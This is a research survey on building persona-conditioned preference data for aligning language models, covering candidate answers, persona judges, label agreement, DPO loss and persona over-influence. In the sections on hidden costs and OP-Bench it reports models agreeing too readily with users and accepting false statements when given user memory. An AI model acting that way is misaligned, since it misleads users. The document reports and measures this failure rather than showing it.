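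They then tested whether the added variety helps a model learn. For the opening questions in PRISM, they built three sets of candidate answers: four samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed it, and these choices became the training labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model expressed the value more strongly after DPO than before, where 50% means no change.

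| Value | One model, separate samples | 21 models, separate samples | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |

Changing the prompt for one model did much more than adding 20 other models. The result was weakest for secular-rational values, probably because the model's default answers already lean that way. A 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, with results between 64.0% and 87.1% for answers written together.

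The method did not always perform best. When Zhang and colleagues put ten example answers in the prompt instead of training the 8-billion-parameter model, the examples written together moved the model away from survival values, with a score of 42.8%. PRISM's original answers left it almost unchanged, at 49.4%.

GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, but it did so for all three sets, so the differences between them should come mostly from the candidates. The test shows that a model can learn to express one value more strongly. A persona is a harder target because it combines many values with practical needs. The test also didn't measure whether people with traditional values liked the new answers.

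For the travel question, asking for answers that reflect diverse values might produce one about visiting relatives, one about safety, one about independence and one about the environment. The nurse's difficulty walking is a need rather than a value, so the answers may not address it. A builder could instead ask for answers that suit different needs and circumstances, though Zhang and colleagues tested only values.

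Asking the model questions in another language can also vary its answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked their questions in Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. The researchers suggest producing answers in one language and translating them into another, but have not tried it.

### What the candidates can leave out

A varied set of answers can leave out one that many people would have chosen. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed them four short answers to each question. Three expressed opposing or balanced values, and the fourth was Llama's default answer. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. In Community Alignment, the first round of each conversation includes a default answer and three others that the model wrote together. In *WikiPersonas*, every candidate comes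 from a prompt aimed at a category of people, so someone who would prefer the default can't choose it.

The answers can also be too similar in style. Tang and colleagues' prompt allowed Zephyr to change the style, length and vocabulary of its answers, but they found that the reasoning mostly changed the content. If the nurse likes a short numbered plan and the student likes a chatty reply, their choices between such candidates won't show these preferences. Wen and colleagues' four fixed rewriting styles vary the manner more than the content. A builder could combine the two methods, but four kinds of advice in four styles make 16 candidates for the judge to compare.

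The most serious risk is that none of the candidates suits the persona. If one answer in 20 would suit the nurse, a set of 50 independent answers has a 92% chance of containing at least one that does, since $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$. A set of four has only a 19% chance. *WikiPersonas* uses filters to choose its four answers rather than picking them at random, but those filters aren't based on the nurse's needs.

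The judge must choose an answer even when all of them are poor. If it chooses the family flats for the nurse because a flat is easier on her legs than a hostel or a tent, the model may learn that she wants activities for children. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that all four answers to a question might be bad, and they suggest scoring each answer separately instead of only picking the best, so that a builder could discard questions without a good answer. But they expect scoring to be much harder for a persona judge than choosing between two texts.

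## How is it decided which answer a persona prefers?

The retired nurse can't say which travel answer she prefers, because she exists only as a description. A builder has to get the label in some other way:

| Method | What the builder starts with | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label by construction | A persona and a question | The instructions behind each answer |
| Persona judge | A persona and several finished answers | A model that predicts the persona's choice |
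| Persona inference | Two finished answers | A model that writes a persona to fit each answer |

### Labels by construction

*PERSONA* always marks the rewrite as chosen, and *PLURAL* marks the answer that supports the respondent's view. These labels take no extra work and don't vary between runs, but they are correct only if the writing model followed its instructions.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took questions from an existing dataset that lists the points each user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that covers those points and a rejected answer that avoids them. Five annotators divided up the 2,830 pairs and scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated those that failed the check. On questions about society and culture, the chosen answers averaged 4.93 for covering the user's points and the rejected ones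 averaged 1.49, so the model had clearly followed its instructions. However, the chosen answers also scored higher for general helpfulness (4.97 against 4.30), so the answers differed in more than their coverage of the user's points.

### Labels from a persona judge

A persona judge can pick whichever answer seems best, even one written for someone else. To label *WikiPersonas*, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 make three pairwise comparisons per question to find which of four answers each celebrity would prefer. With 50 personas and 200 questions each, that comes to 30,000 comparisons.

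Judges have known weaknesses, such as favouring the answer they see first or the longer one. They also have to choose when the persona gives them nothing to go on. Singh and colleagues describe how a persona with no information about diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. They built several safeguards into *FSPO*:

1. **Refining vague personas.** Where the persona doesn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds a matching detail to the description.
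2. **Labelling again.** GPT-4o labels all of the persona's pairs afresh, using the finished description.
3. **Checking both orders.** GPT-4o sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and the researchers drop any pair whose label changes.
4. **Limiting disagreement.** The researchers measure how often users' labels differ and regenerate the data if they differ too much.

They also told GPT-4o to ignore length, and they used comparisons because they found that scoring each answer separately gave noisy results.

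To test the refinement, they sampled labels repeatedly and measured their entropy. If a share $s$ of the labels favours one of the two answers, the entropy is

$$H(s) = -s \log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$$

The entropy is 0 when the labels always agree and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they split evenly. Refinement reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is like going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. The original labels may have been even less reliable than a 66–34 split suggests. Singh and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt, and ten tosses of a fair coin have a measured entropy of 0.64 nats on average, because they seldom split exactly five and five. If they calculated the entropy from each set of ten, the unrefined personas gave labels no more consistent than coin tosses.

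Low entropy shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they are correct. GPT-4o's random choice becomes part of the persona, so later labels agree with it. This is harmless for a fictional persona, which has no real tastes to get wrong. Doing the same with *PLURAL*'s survey respondents would attribute invented tastes to real people.

The order check also has limits. It removes all the labels from a judge that always picks the first answer, but it keeps half the labels from a judge that guesses at random, because random guesses pick the same answer in both orders half the time.

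The limit on disagreement is meant to help *FSPO* train a model to work out a new user's tastes from a few choices, since the model can carry over more of what it has learned if users' tastes overlap. But the limit also removes some of the conflict that persona-specific data should capture.

### Personas that fit an existing pair

Balepur and colleagues instead infer personas from answers. They start with ordinary preference datasets, in which each pair of answers already has a pooled label, and ask a model who might prefer each answer. In one example, a user asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. The chosen answer is simple and direct, while the rejected one also explains how to package the brownies. The model infers that the first would suit someone who values simplicity and the second would suit someone practical.

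The prompt asks for a one-sentence persona that describes broad characteristics and doesn't copy phrases from the answers. The researchers also filtered out harmful and low-quality answers, because only personas like "the user is unethical" could explain a preference for them.

GPT-4o checked each persona by choosing which of the two answers that person would prefer. It chose the intended answer 91% of the time for personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the nine models tested. Accuracy for Llama's personas was only 6 percentage points lower for rejected answers than for chosen ones. Three doctoral students agreed with 90% of GPT-4o's judgements. They also rated 80 personas, and found those for rejected answers similarly plausible but likely to describe fewer people.

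Persona inference produces two opposed personas for the same two answers, so a builder can turn any suitable pair of answers into a reciprocal pair. But the persona may do little more than state the preference. One published persona is "direct and to-the-point, preferring concise and specific information sources", and its preferred answer is short and names a website. A model trained on this pair learns to follow a stated preference. The nurse's description is harder to use because it mentions her difficulty in walking, and the model must infer that she may want a lift.

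### How much of the agreement is chance

Builders usually validate a persona judge by comparing its choices with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of pairs on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides chose independently at their overall rates. Suppose the judge and a participant each prefer the longer answer 80% of the time. They would agree by chance on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$. If each instead prefers the longer answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 80% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.6.

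Three recent checks show how much this matters. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students chose the more personalized and useful of two answers for a given profile. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked annotators which of two conversations a described user would find more satisfying, and allowed ties. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared language model judges with each other using Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. The last column gives the chance agreement calculated from the other two figures.

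| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and majority of students, *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles* | 90% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Judges with each other, *From Feelings to Metrics* | 78% | 0.39 | 64% |
| Judges and annotators, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | 59% | 0.34 | 38% |
| Annotators with each other, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* | 47% | 0.19 | 35% |

The second and third rows have similar kappas, although agreement is 78% in one and 59% in the other. In the dialogue study, part of the disagreement came from ties. Annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while one judge did so in 0.6% of pairs and the other in 7.4%. Without ties, agreement between judges and annotators rose to 76%. Preference pairs have no label for "about the same", so a judge that rarely calls a tie makes weak preferences look like firm ones.

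### Agreement with people who imitate the persona

Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people playing *PERSONA*'s personas and found kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Four people imitated each persona and answered ten questions, and the researchers took the majority answer of three, with the fourth as a spare. If chance agreement was about 50%, these kappas mean that GPT-4 and the participants agreed on eight or nine questions out of ten. With only ten questions per persona, a single answer can move the kappa from 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers also report that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, although they used GPT-4 to build the dataset.

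In *WikiPersonas*, Tang and colleagues' annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time. If each choice was between two answers and the labels were evenly split, this would be a kappa of 0.56. No celebrities labelled any answers, but Tang and colleagues suggest asking them to in future work.

All these checks compare a model's guess about a person with another person's guess. To find out whether the guesses are right, researchers need choices made by the people described.

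### Agreement with the people described

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, used datasets in which people had recorded their own details and choices. They gave several models a person's profile, a question and two possible answers, and asked which one that person had chosen. GPT-4 was right about 73% of the time on PRISM and 63% on OpinionQA, a set of Pew survey questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

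They then repeated the test with less of each profile. The percentages below come from adding up their counts of correct answers for GPT-4.

| Information in the profile | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 73% | 63% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 71% | 61% |
| Religion only | 73% | 59% |

On PRISM, a person's religion alone worked as well as the full profile, so GPT-4 must have mostly chosen the better answer regardless of who was asking. Dong and colleagues similarly note that many PRISM answers differ so much in quality that the choice is clear without a persona. OpinionQA's survey options don't differ in quality this way, and there the full profile added about 5 points.

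People did about as well as GPT-4. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three people imitating the respondent was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Two imitators agreed only about 60% of the time. The main limit is therefore probably how little the descriptions reveal about the respondents. Dong and colleagues call this persona sparsity. Their example is that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about what they like to drink.

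They also had GPT-4 rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and looked separately at choices above a threshold of 80. On OpinionQA, this kept 16% of the questions and raised accuracy to 80%. On PRISM, it kept 12% and raised accuracy to 91%. A builder could use such a threshold to discard doubtful labels. But when GPT-4 received only a person's religion on PRISM, it was still certain about 92 pairs (down from 120) and right on 88% of them. These must mostly be pairs in which one answer is better for nearly everyone, so keeping only confident labels would select the pairs that reveal least about the persona. *FSPO*'s order check carries the same risk, since a large difference in quality also makes a label stable.

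Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tried to remove such pairs. They kept 723 users from PRISM and only the pairs on which five language model judges strongly disagreed. Three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, then predicted the users' choices. The models were right 52 to 54% of the time without information about the user and 54 to 55% with demographic details, which did not help the largest model. The first result is low partly because the pairs were chosen to divide judges. But if demographics explained much of the disagreement between users, adding them should have helped more.

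Examples of the user's earlier choices were more useful, raising the 70-billion-parameter model to 57.8%. A prose persona that the model inferred from those choices, without the examples, left it at 53.8%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, the examples gave 62.0% and the inferred persona gave 53.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model did benefit from a prose persona on Chatbot Arena, so the result may depend on the model as well as the description.

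*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or stay neutral. With no personal information, models correctly predicted an average of 45% of harmlessness judgements and 50% of helpfulness judgements, compared with a third for random guessing. Including examples of the annotator's own judgements raised these averages by 3 points and 1 point respectively. The best results came from also including the annotator's spoken explanations, which took longer to collect. With eight such examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58% for harmlessness and 56% for helpfulness.

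On average, though, the personalised predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most common label. Annotators who often departed from the majority were the hardest to predict. They would also gain most from persona-specific data, so a judge's average accuracy may overstate how well it labels the pairs that matter most. He and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to repeat their judgements later, so it isn't clear how much better any judge could have done.

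None of these tests used models released in the past year. Stronger judges may make better use of a profile, but they can't infer preferences that the profile contains no evidence of.

### When a pair teaches the persona

Even a correct label may teach a model nothing about the persona. To see why, consider the margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. For the train answer $y_1$ and the tent answer $y_2$, the margin for persona $p$ is

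$$m_p = \beta \log \rho_p(y_1) - \beta \log \rho_p(y_2)$$

In a reciprocal pair, the nurse prefers $y_1$ and the student prefers $y_2$, so the average loss over the two records is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(m_{\text{nurse}}) - \log \sigma(-m_{\text{student}})\big]$$

A model that ignores the persona gives both people the same margin $m$. It counts as $m$ in the nurse's record and as $-m$ in the student's, and the loss becomes

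$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2 + e^{m} + e^{-m}\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log 4 = \log 2 \approx 0.693$$

The inequality holds because $e^{m} + e^{-m}$ is at least 2. The same minimum applies to a model that ignores Gallego's opposite instructions.

Edited pairs have no such limit, because a model can fit them by making the default answer less likely for every persona. The margin $m$ is then positive in both records, and the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ approaches zero as $m$ grows.

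| Size of the margin | Reciprocal pair, persona ignored | Reciprocal pair, persona used | Edited pairs, persona ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 1.549 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The shortcut also slows later learning. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.047 when the margin $m$ reaches 3. Once the model has learned to avoid the default answer, each edited pair has less than a tenth of its original effect, and the model may never learn what distinguishes the nurse from the student.

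Most datasets fall between these extremes. If a share $s$ of personas prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the lowest average loss for a model that ignores the persona is the entropy $H(s)$ defined above. This is 0.693 for an even split, 0.325 if 90% agree and 0 if everyone does. Reading the persona can lower the loss by at most $H(s)$. *FSPO*'s limit on disagreement therefore makes the data easier to learn from but also reduces how much a model can gain from the persona.

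A builder can test for the problem by hiding the personas and seeing how well a model predicts the labels. In a dataset made entirely of reciprocal pairs, the model could do no better than 50%. Ma and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose models on their constructed pairs without showing them the user's profile. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. They think this is because users' wishes partly overlap with what most people want. Adding the raw profile, a set of the user's earlier questions, made the models less accurate. Accuracy recovered when another model first turned the profile into a list of points the user would probably want covered.

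The argument about the loss also fits the results for *WikiPersonas*, where models trained on one celebrity's pairs improved on other celebrities' personal questions but not on the shared ones. Only the shared questions have conflicting labels for the same answers.

Tang and colleagues also compared ways of identifying the person to a single model trained on many celebrities' data. An arbitrary code for each celebrity helped little more than no identification, even for celebrities in the training data. Such codes allow a loss below $\log 2$, but the model has to learn what each one stands for from only 100 pairs. A numerical summary of the user's past choices worked well on personal questions and poorly on shared ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that such summaries represent opposites poorly, since "I like lamp" and "I don't like lamp" have similar embeddings. Accurate prose descriptions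 worked best on shared questions. Training on conflicting labels rewards the model for using the persona, but the persona must also contain information that explains the choice.

A judge's errors can also produce what look like reciprocal pairs. If the judge guesses at random for both the nurse and the student, it will give them opposite labels half the time. The two-way test that Wen and colleagues use for reciprocal pairs would remove most of these guesses, because random choices pass it only once in 16 attempts. It would not remove consistent errors, because a judge with a fixed and mistaken idea of what retired nurses want would pass every time.

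## When does the persona take over the answer?

A pair can be labeled correctly even when the chosen answer is poor. The retired nurse would probably pick the answer about trains and lifts even if it mentioned her old job in every paragraph, and a model tuned on that pair could learn to mention it too. This is over-influence, where persona details shape the answer more than the question warrants. The table shows four forms of it.

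| Form | The nurse's question | Over-influenced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details inserted | How do I get a refund for a cancelled train? | The correct steps, plus a remark about the patience she learned on the wards |
| Factual question turned into personal advice | Which countries use the euro? | A few euro countries with flat city centres |
| Unstated traits invented | What should I pack for a week in Lisbon? | Presents for her grandchildren, whom the persona never mentions |
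| Correctness lost | Is a rail pass always cheaper than single tickets? | Yes, because the persona says she likes rail passes |

The boundary is partly a matter of judgement. An answer about refunds could sensibly add that she can apply online if the station is hard for her to reach, even though this also uses the persona.

### The two papers behind the worry

Tang and colleagues hid the persona from the model that wrote their answers because earlier work suggested that including it "may over-influence the response". They cited two papers from 2024 for this, but neither tested preference data written for users described by a persona.

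Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied feedback that applies only in some situations, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. A model that overgeneralises this feedback drops emojis everywhere. They used 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, and tested each on three kinds of prompt. If the feedback is to answer certain Python questions with code alone, the prompts might be:

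- **In scope**: write a basic queue in Python.
- **Near scope**: is Python or Julia more popular for language processing?
- **Out of scope**: when did the Haitian Revolution begin?

They built training pairs for the in-scope prompts much as *PERSONA* does, by having a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model revise its own answers to follow the feedback. To score a method, they compared its answers with the original model's on a scale from −1 to 1. The first column below gives the average gain in following the feedback on in-scope prompts. The second gives the average size of the change, in either direction, on prompts where the answer should stay the same.

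| Method | Gain where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs | 0.326 | 0.517 |

The prompts told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, which evidently wasn't enough. When the model reasoned about relevance before answering, the unwanted change halved, but much of the wanted gain was lost too. DPO on in-scope pairs had the worst result in both columns. The columns aren't directly comparable, since random differences between answers add to the second and mostly cancel in the first. Even so, the test shows that pairs of this kind can change a model's behaviour well outside the situations they were written for.

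In the other paper, *PANDA*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2024) studied conversations in which a model plays a character described in a few short sentences. They defined overuse as either bringing in attributes that don't fit the other speaker's topic or using too many that do. In one conversation, the other speaker mentions having three sisters, all nurses, and Mistral's reply moves on to cooking for its character's mother and walking a dog. To measure overuse, they sorted attributes into 14 topics, such as family and food, and compared the topics in each reply with those in the remark it answered. Off-topic attributes carry the heavier penalty. On a scale where 1 is the worst, Mistral's reply scored 0.86, while ChatGPT's reply, which kept to sisters and nursing, scored 0.39.

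### Irrelevant details and narrower advice

In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) tested whether a model uses more of a description just because more of it is in the prompt. They varied how many of a character's attributes the model received, and separated remarks whose topic matched at least one attribute from remarks that matched none. The table shows averages for four models on PersonaChat, a set of everyday conversations. "Consistency" is an existing measure of how well a reply reflects the description.

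| Attributes in the prompt | Overuse, matching topic | Overuse, no matching topic | Consistency, matching topic | Consistency, no matching topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.598 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| Matching ones only | 0.753 | – | 0.622 | – |
| One unrelated attribute added | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.754 | 0.517 |
| All | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.868 | 0.919 |

Overuse rose with every addition. The increases are more informative than the levels, because a model with no attributes still scored about 0.6. A second dataset with longer descriptions showed the same pattern, although overuse hardly rose there when the topic matched. The pattern also held after adding a description of the other speaker, which makes the test more like the situation of an assistant that has a description of its user.

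The consistency columns matter most to anyone building a dataset. Consistency was highest when the model had every attribute, even for remarks unrelated to any of them. A builder who kept the answers that best reflected the persona would therefore favour those that overuse it. Shin and colleagues propose a replacement measure that compares the topics of the reply with those of the remark, but its correlation with human judgements of appropriateness was only 0.09. The correlations for the older measures were all within 0.05 of zero, so none of these measures can replace human checks.

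Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a user profile, excerpts from the user's past conversations, both, or neither. Many of their 3,000 test cases were mathematics and general-knowledge questions, reworded as chat, whose answers don't depend on who is asking. User information worsened the models' scores for irrelevant personalization by an average of 45.9% and their scores for agreeing too readily with the user by 61.7%.

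In the same study, Wang and colleagues measured how user information narrows advice. They combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended questions, collected about 20 possible suggestions for each question, and marked which ones would be useful to each persona. Then they checked which useful suggestions the models left out. For the nurse, an answer focused on trains might omit a cheap direct flight from a small airport with little walking. The average degradation was 41.7%. Personalization is meant to narrow advice somewhat, so they counted useful suggestions separately from the total.

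*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with four memory systems, which store and retrieve facts about a user. The 1,700 test cases came from long conversations involving 20 people. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table shows three parts of the test for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 is a perfect score. RAG retrieves passages from past conversations, while MemU summarises those conversations into a profile of the user.

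| Test | No memory | RAG | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question unrelated to the user | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Question that only seems related to the user | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Resisting a user's false statement | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |

A model without memory can hardly fail the first two tests, since it has no personal details to insert. The third row is more informative because a model can accept a false statement with or without memory, and GPT-4o-mini accepted them far more often when it had information about the user. Hu and colleagues also found that the models gave each word of retrieved memory, on average, more than twice as much attention as each word of the question.

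### Traits nobody mentioned

A detailed persona gives the model more to overuse, and a sparse one leaves it more to invent. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 personas and asked for six kinds of personal text, including a gift suggestion and a description of the person's flat. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted the 143,616 resulting claims about these people into four groups:

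| Type of claim | Average share |
|---|---|
| Grounded: repeats what the person revealed | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step beyond it | 32.5% |
| Stereotype: rests on what such people are usually like | 10.5% |
| Fabricated: no basis in the facts | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues count the last two groups as over-inference. Every model's over-inference rate was between 35% and 49%. Newer models did only somewhat better, with rates of 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o-mini. A human annotator who couldn't see the judge's labels agreed with the judge about whether a claim was over-inference on 95% of 400 claims.

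These rates depended heavily on the task, ranging from 27% for gifts to 59% for flats. It is hard to describe a stranger's home from three facts without making something up. Most questions in preference datasets are more like the gift request, and *PERSONA*'s profiles contain up to 33 attributes, so the share of invented claims there may well be lower.

Having generators check their own work may not help a builder choose between them. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, although with so few models the trend could be due to chance. The self-check did help somewhat to find the weaker claims within a single model's output.

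### What happens to correctness

The role given to a model can also change how well it carries out a task. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' answers to real user requests with and without the role the user had assigned, such as cardiologist. They added rules that software could check, such as using no commas, to both versions. Strict compliance with these rules was 17 to 30 points lower with the role in every model.

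Accuracy about the subject held up better, rising slightly or moderately in seven of the eight models, and expert depth also rose in seven. The average score for avoiding unsupported detail changed little, from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.9, although Ji and colleagues warn that roles lead to more of it. These roles describe the model rather than the user. Telling the model that the user is a nurse doesn't tell it to write like one, so the effect on rule-following could be smaller.

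### From assistants' answers to training data

Most of these studies tested the answers that models give, not data for training them:

| Study | Whom the description concerns | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and colleagues | Nobody (a rule from the user) | Generated pairs and a model tuned on them |
| Kim and colleagues | The model's character and the other speaker | Replies |
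| Shin and colleagues | Mainly the model's character | Replies |
| Wang and colleagues | The user | Answers |
| Hu and colleagues | The user | Answers from assistants with memory |
| Sun and colleagues | The user | Answers |
| Ji and colleagues | The role the model plays | Answers |

The results on answers are still relevant, because a model that writes a chosen answer from a persona prompt does much the same job as an assistant with a user profile. The same faults probably occur in the data, but their frequency may differ. Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues deliberately chose many questions for which the user's details were irrelevant, while builders of persona data often look for questions on which people differ. *PERSONA*'s revision prompt also tells the model to be subtle, although a related check found that about a third of personalized answers were not.

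Training can then amplify whatever excess the data contain. Stephan and colleagues worked out what a model learns when one source writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Suppose a persona prompt produces the chosen answer and the rejected one is the default. The pairs then fit the Bradley-Terry model with this reward:

$$r(p, x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, p)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

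The reward depends on how much more likely an answer becomes when the persona is in the prompt, whether or not the nurse would like it. A needless remark about nursing earns a high reward because default answers almost never contain one. If training fits the pairs exactly, DPO multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, p)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

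Suppose the persona prompt doubles the odds that an answer contains the remark. At $\beta = 0.1$, training would multiply those odds by another $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Real training stops well short of this. The result also holds only roughly for edited pairs, because it assumes the two answers are independent. But it shows why a small excess in the data can grow in the model.

Reciprocal pairs don't solve this. Answers written for the student rarely mention nursing either, so the remark still distinguishes the nurse's chosen answer from her rejected one. Persona-blind generation removes the main source of such remarks, but a judge could still favour the few that appear if it treats references to the persona as evidence of a good fit.

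### What *PERSONA*'s leave-one-out test shows

Castricato and colleagues checked whether any one attribute dominates the preferences in *PERSONA*. For each attribute, they built 40 small personas with three other attributes, then made a copy of each with the attribute added. They had a model revise baseline answers to 20 questions for every persona. They used Cohen's kappa to compare the choices with and without the extra attribute. A low kappa means adding the attribute changed many choices. They concluded that the persona as a whole steers preferences but "no single attribute overpowers the persona".

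This is useful evidence against failures such as a model deciding every question by political party, but it doesn't show that the persona as a whole has a proportionate influence. The test measures only which answers the judge chose, so an attribute could add a needless remark to every answer without changing any choice. Kappa also combines all 20 questions, so it could look moderate even if an attribute had far too much effect on one question and none on the rest. And nobody specified beforehand which questions each attribute should affect, so there is no standard for calling an influence too large.

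The personas in the test were also much smaller than those in the dataset. Suppose each attribute independently has a 5% chance of causing an unneeded remark. Then 19% of answers would contain at least one such remark with four attributes ($1 - 0.95^4$), and 82% would with 33 ($1 - 0.95^{33}$). Most answers written for the full persona would therefore show over-influence, even though no single attribute dominates.

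### Passing on only the relevant attributes

The simplest remedy is to remove irrelevant attributes before the model writes, as Castricato and colleagues did by summarizing the persona. In Shin and colleagues' test, giving the model only the attributes that matched the topic reduced overuse from 0.859 to 0.753. Matching by topic would be risky for the nurse, because her difficulty in walking belongs under health and a filter for travel attributes would discard the detail that matters most.

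Matching by similarity of meaning can also select irrelevant facts. If the nurse asks when Florence Nightingale opened her nursing school, the nurse's own career is close in meaning to the question but irrelevant to the answer. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved highly similar memories for such questions, and the models then used them. Reranking, filtering or compressing the retrieved memories helped only partly and often made personalization worse where it was wanted.

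Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the model internally. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, once with all the attributes and once with only the matching ones. The average difference represents the model's tendency to overuse attributes, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model wrote its reply. For Llama 3.1, this reduced overuse from 0.917 to 0.743, while step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 0.867. Human judges found the corrected replies more appropriate in 60 to 76% of comparisons. A builder could use this method to generate chosen answers if the generator is an open model.

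For some questions, it is best to leave the persona out. When Tang and colleagues gave their tuned model descriptions of different celebrities, its scores on general tests of safety, reasoning and factual accuracy varied by up to 10% between celebrities. Without any description, the scores were closer to the untuned model's. Tang and colleagues suggest omitting the persona when a question concerns objective facts. This would work for the list of euro countries, but whether a rail pass is worth buying depends on the trips the nurse is planning.

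### Including questions where nothing should change

A dataset can also contain examples in which the persona makes no difference. Stephan and colleagues added near-scope and out-of-scope prompts to their training data, each with the original model's own answer, and trained on everything together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

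$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the loss for imitating a given answer, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly the model must keep its old behaviour. Compared with DPO on the in-scope pairs alone, this reduced unwanted change from 0.517 to 0.150 and raised the gain where the feedback applied from 0.326 to 0.563. The model followed the feedback much less when it had to match the original model's full set of word probabilities instead of just imitating its answers.

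For persona data, the near-scope examples would be questions like the one about Nightingale. *PERSONA* has no such pairs, because it always marks the default answer as rejected. A builder could add them by marking the default answer as chosen and a version full of nursing remarks as rejected. Stephan and colleagues used 960 near-scope prompts for each piece of feedback, which would come to about 1.5 million for *PERSONA*'s 1,586 personas. A single model that takes the persona as input might need far fewer, if what it learns about the nurse also applies to the student.

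### Pairs in which the chosen answer resists the persona

In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built and tested pairs of roughly this kind. They started with 422 questions that call for weighing options, have no single correct answer and don't depend on who asks. Three people had to agree on every question. The researchers then put a user attribute, such as age, occupation or disability, before each question and looked at how the model's reasoning changed.

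To measure the change, Fang and colleagues had a model label each reasoning step with one of 11 types of value, such as preventing harm. They aligned the sequence of labels with the one from the same question without the user attribute, then calculated "drift", the number of mismatches divided by the length of the longer sequence. Meaningless filler before the question did not significantly increase drift, but disclosures such as a bereavement caused a large increase. User attributes raised drift in all four models tested, and being transgender or having a disability was usually among the attributes with the largest effects. The final answers often still looked reasonable, but people rated them less helpful and more distracted.

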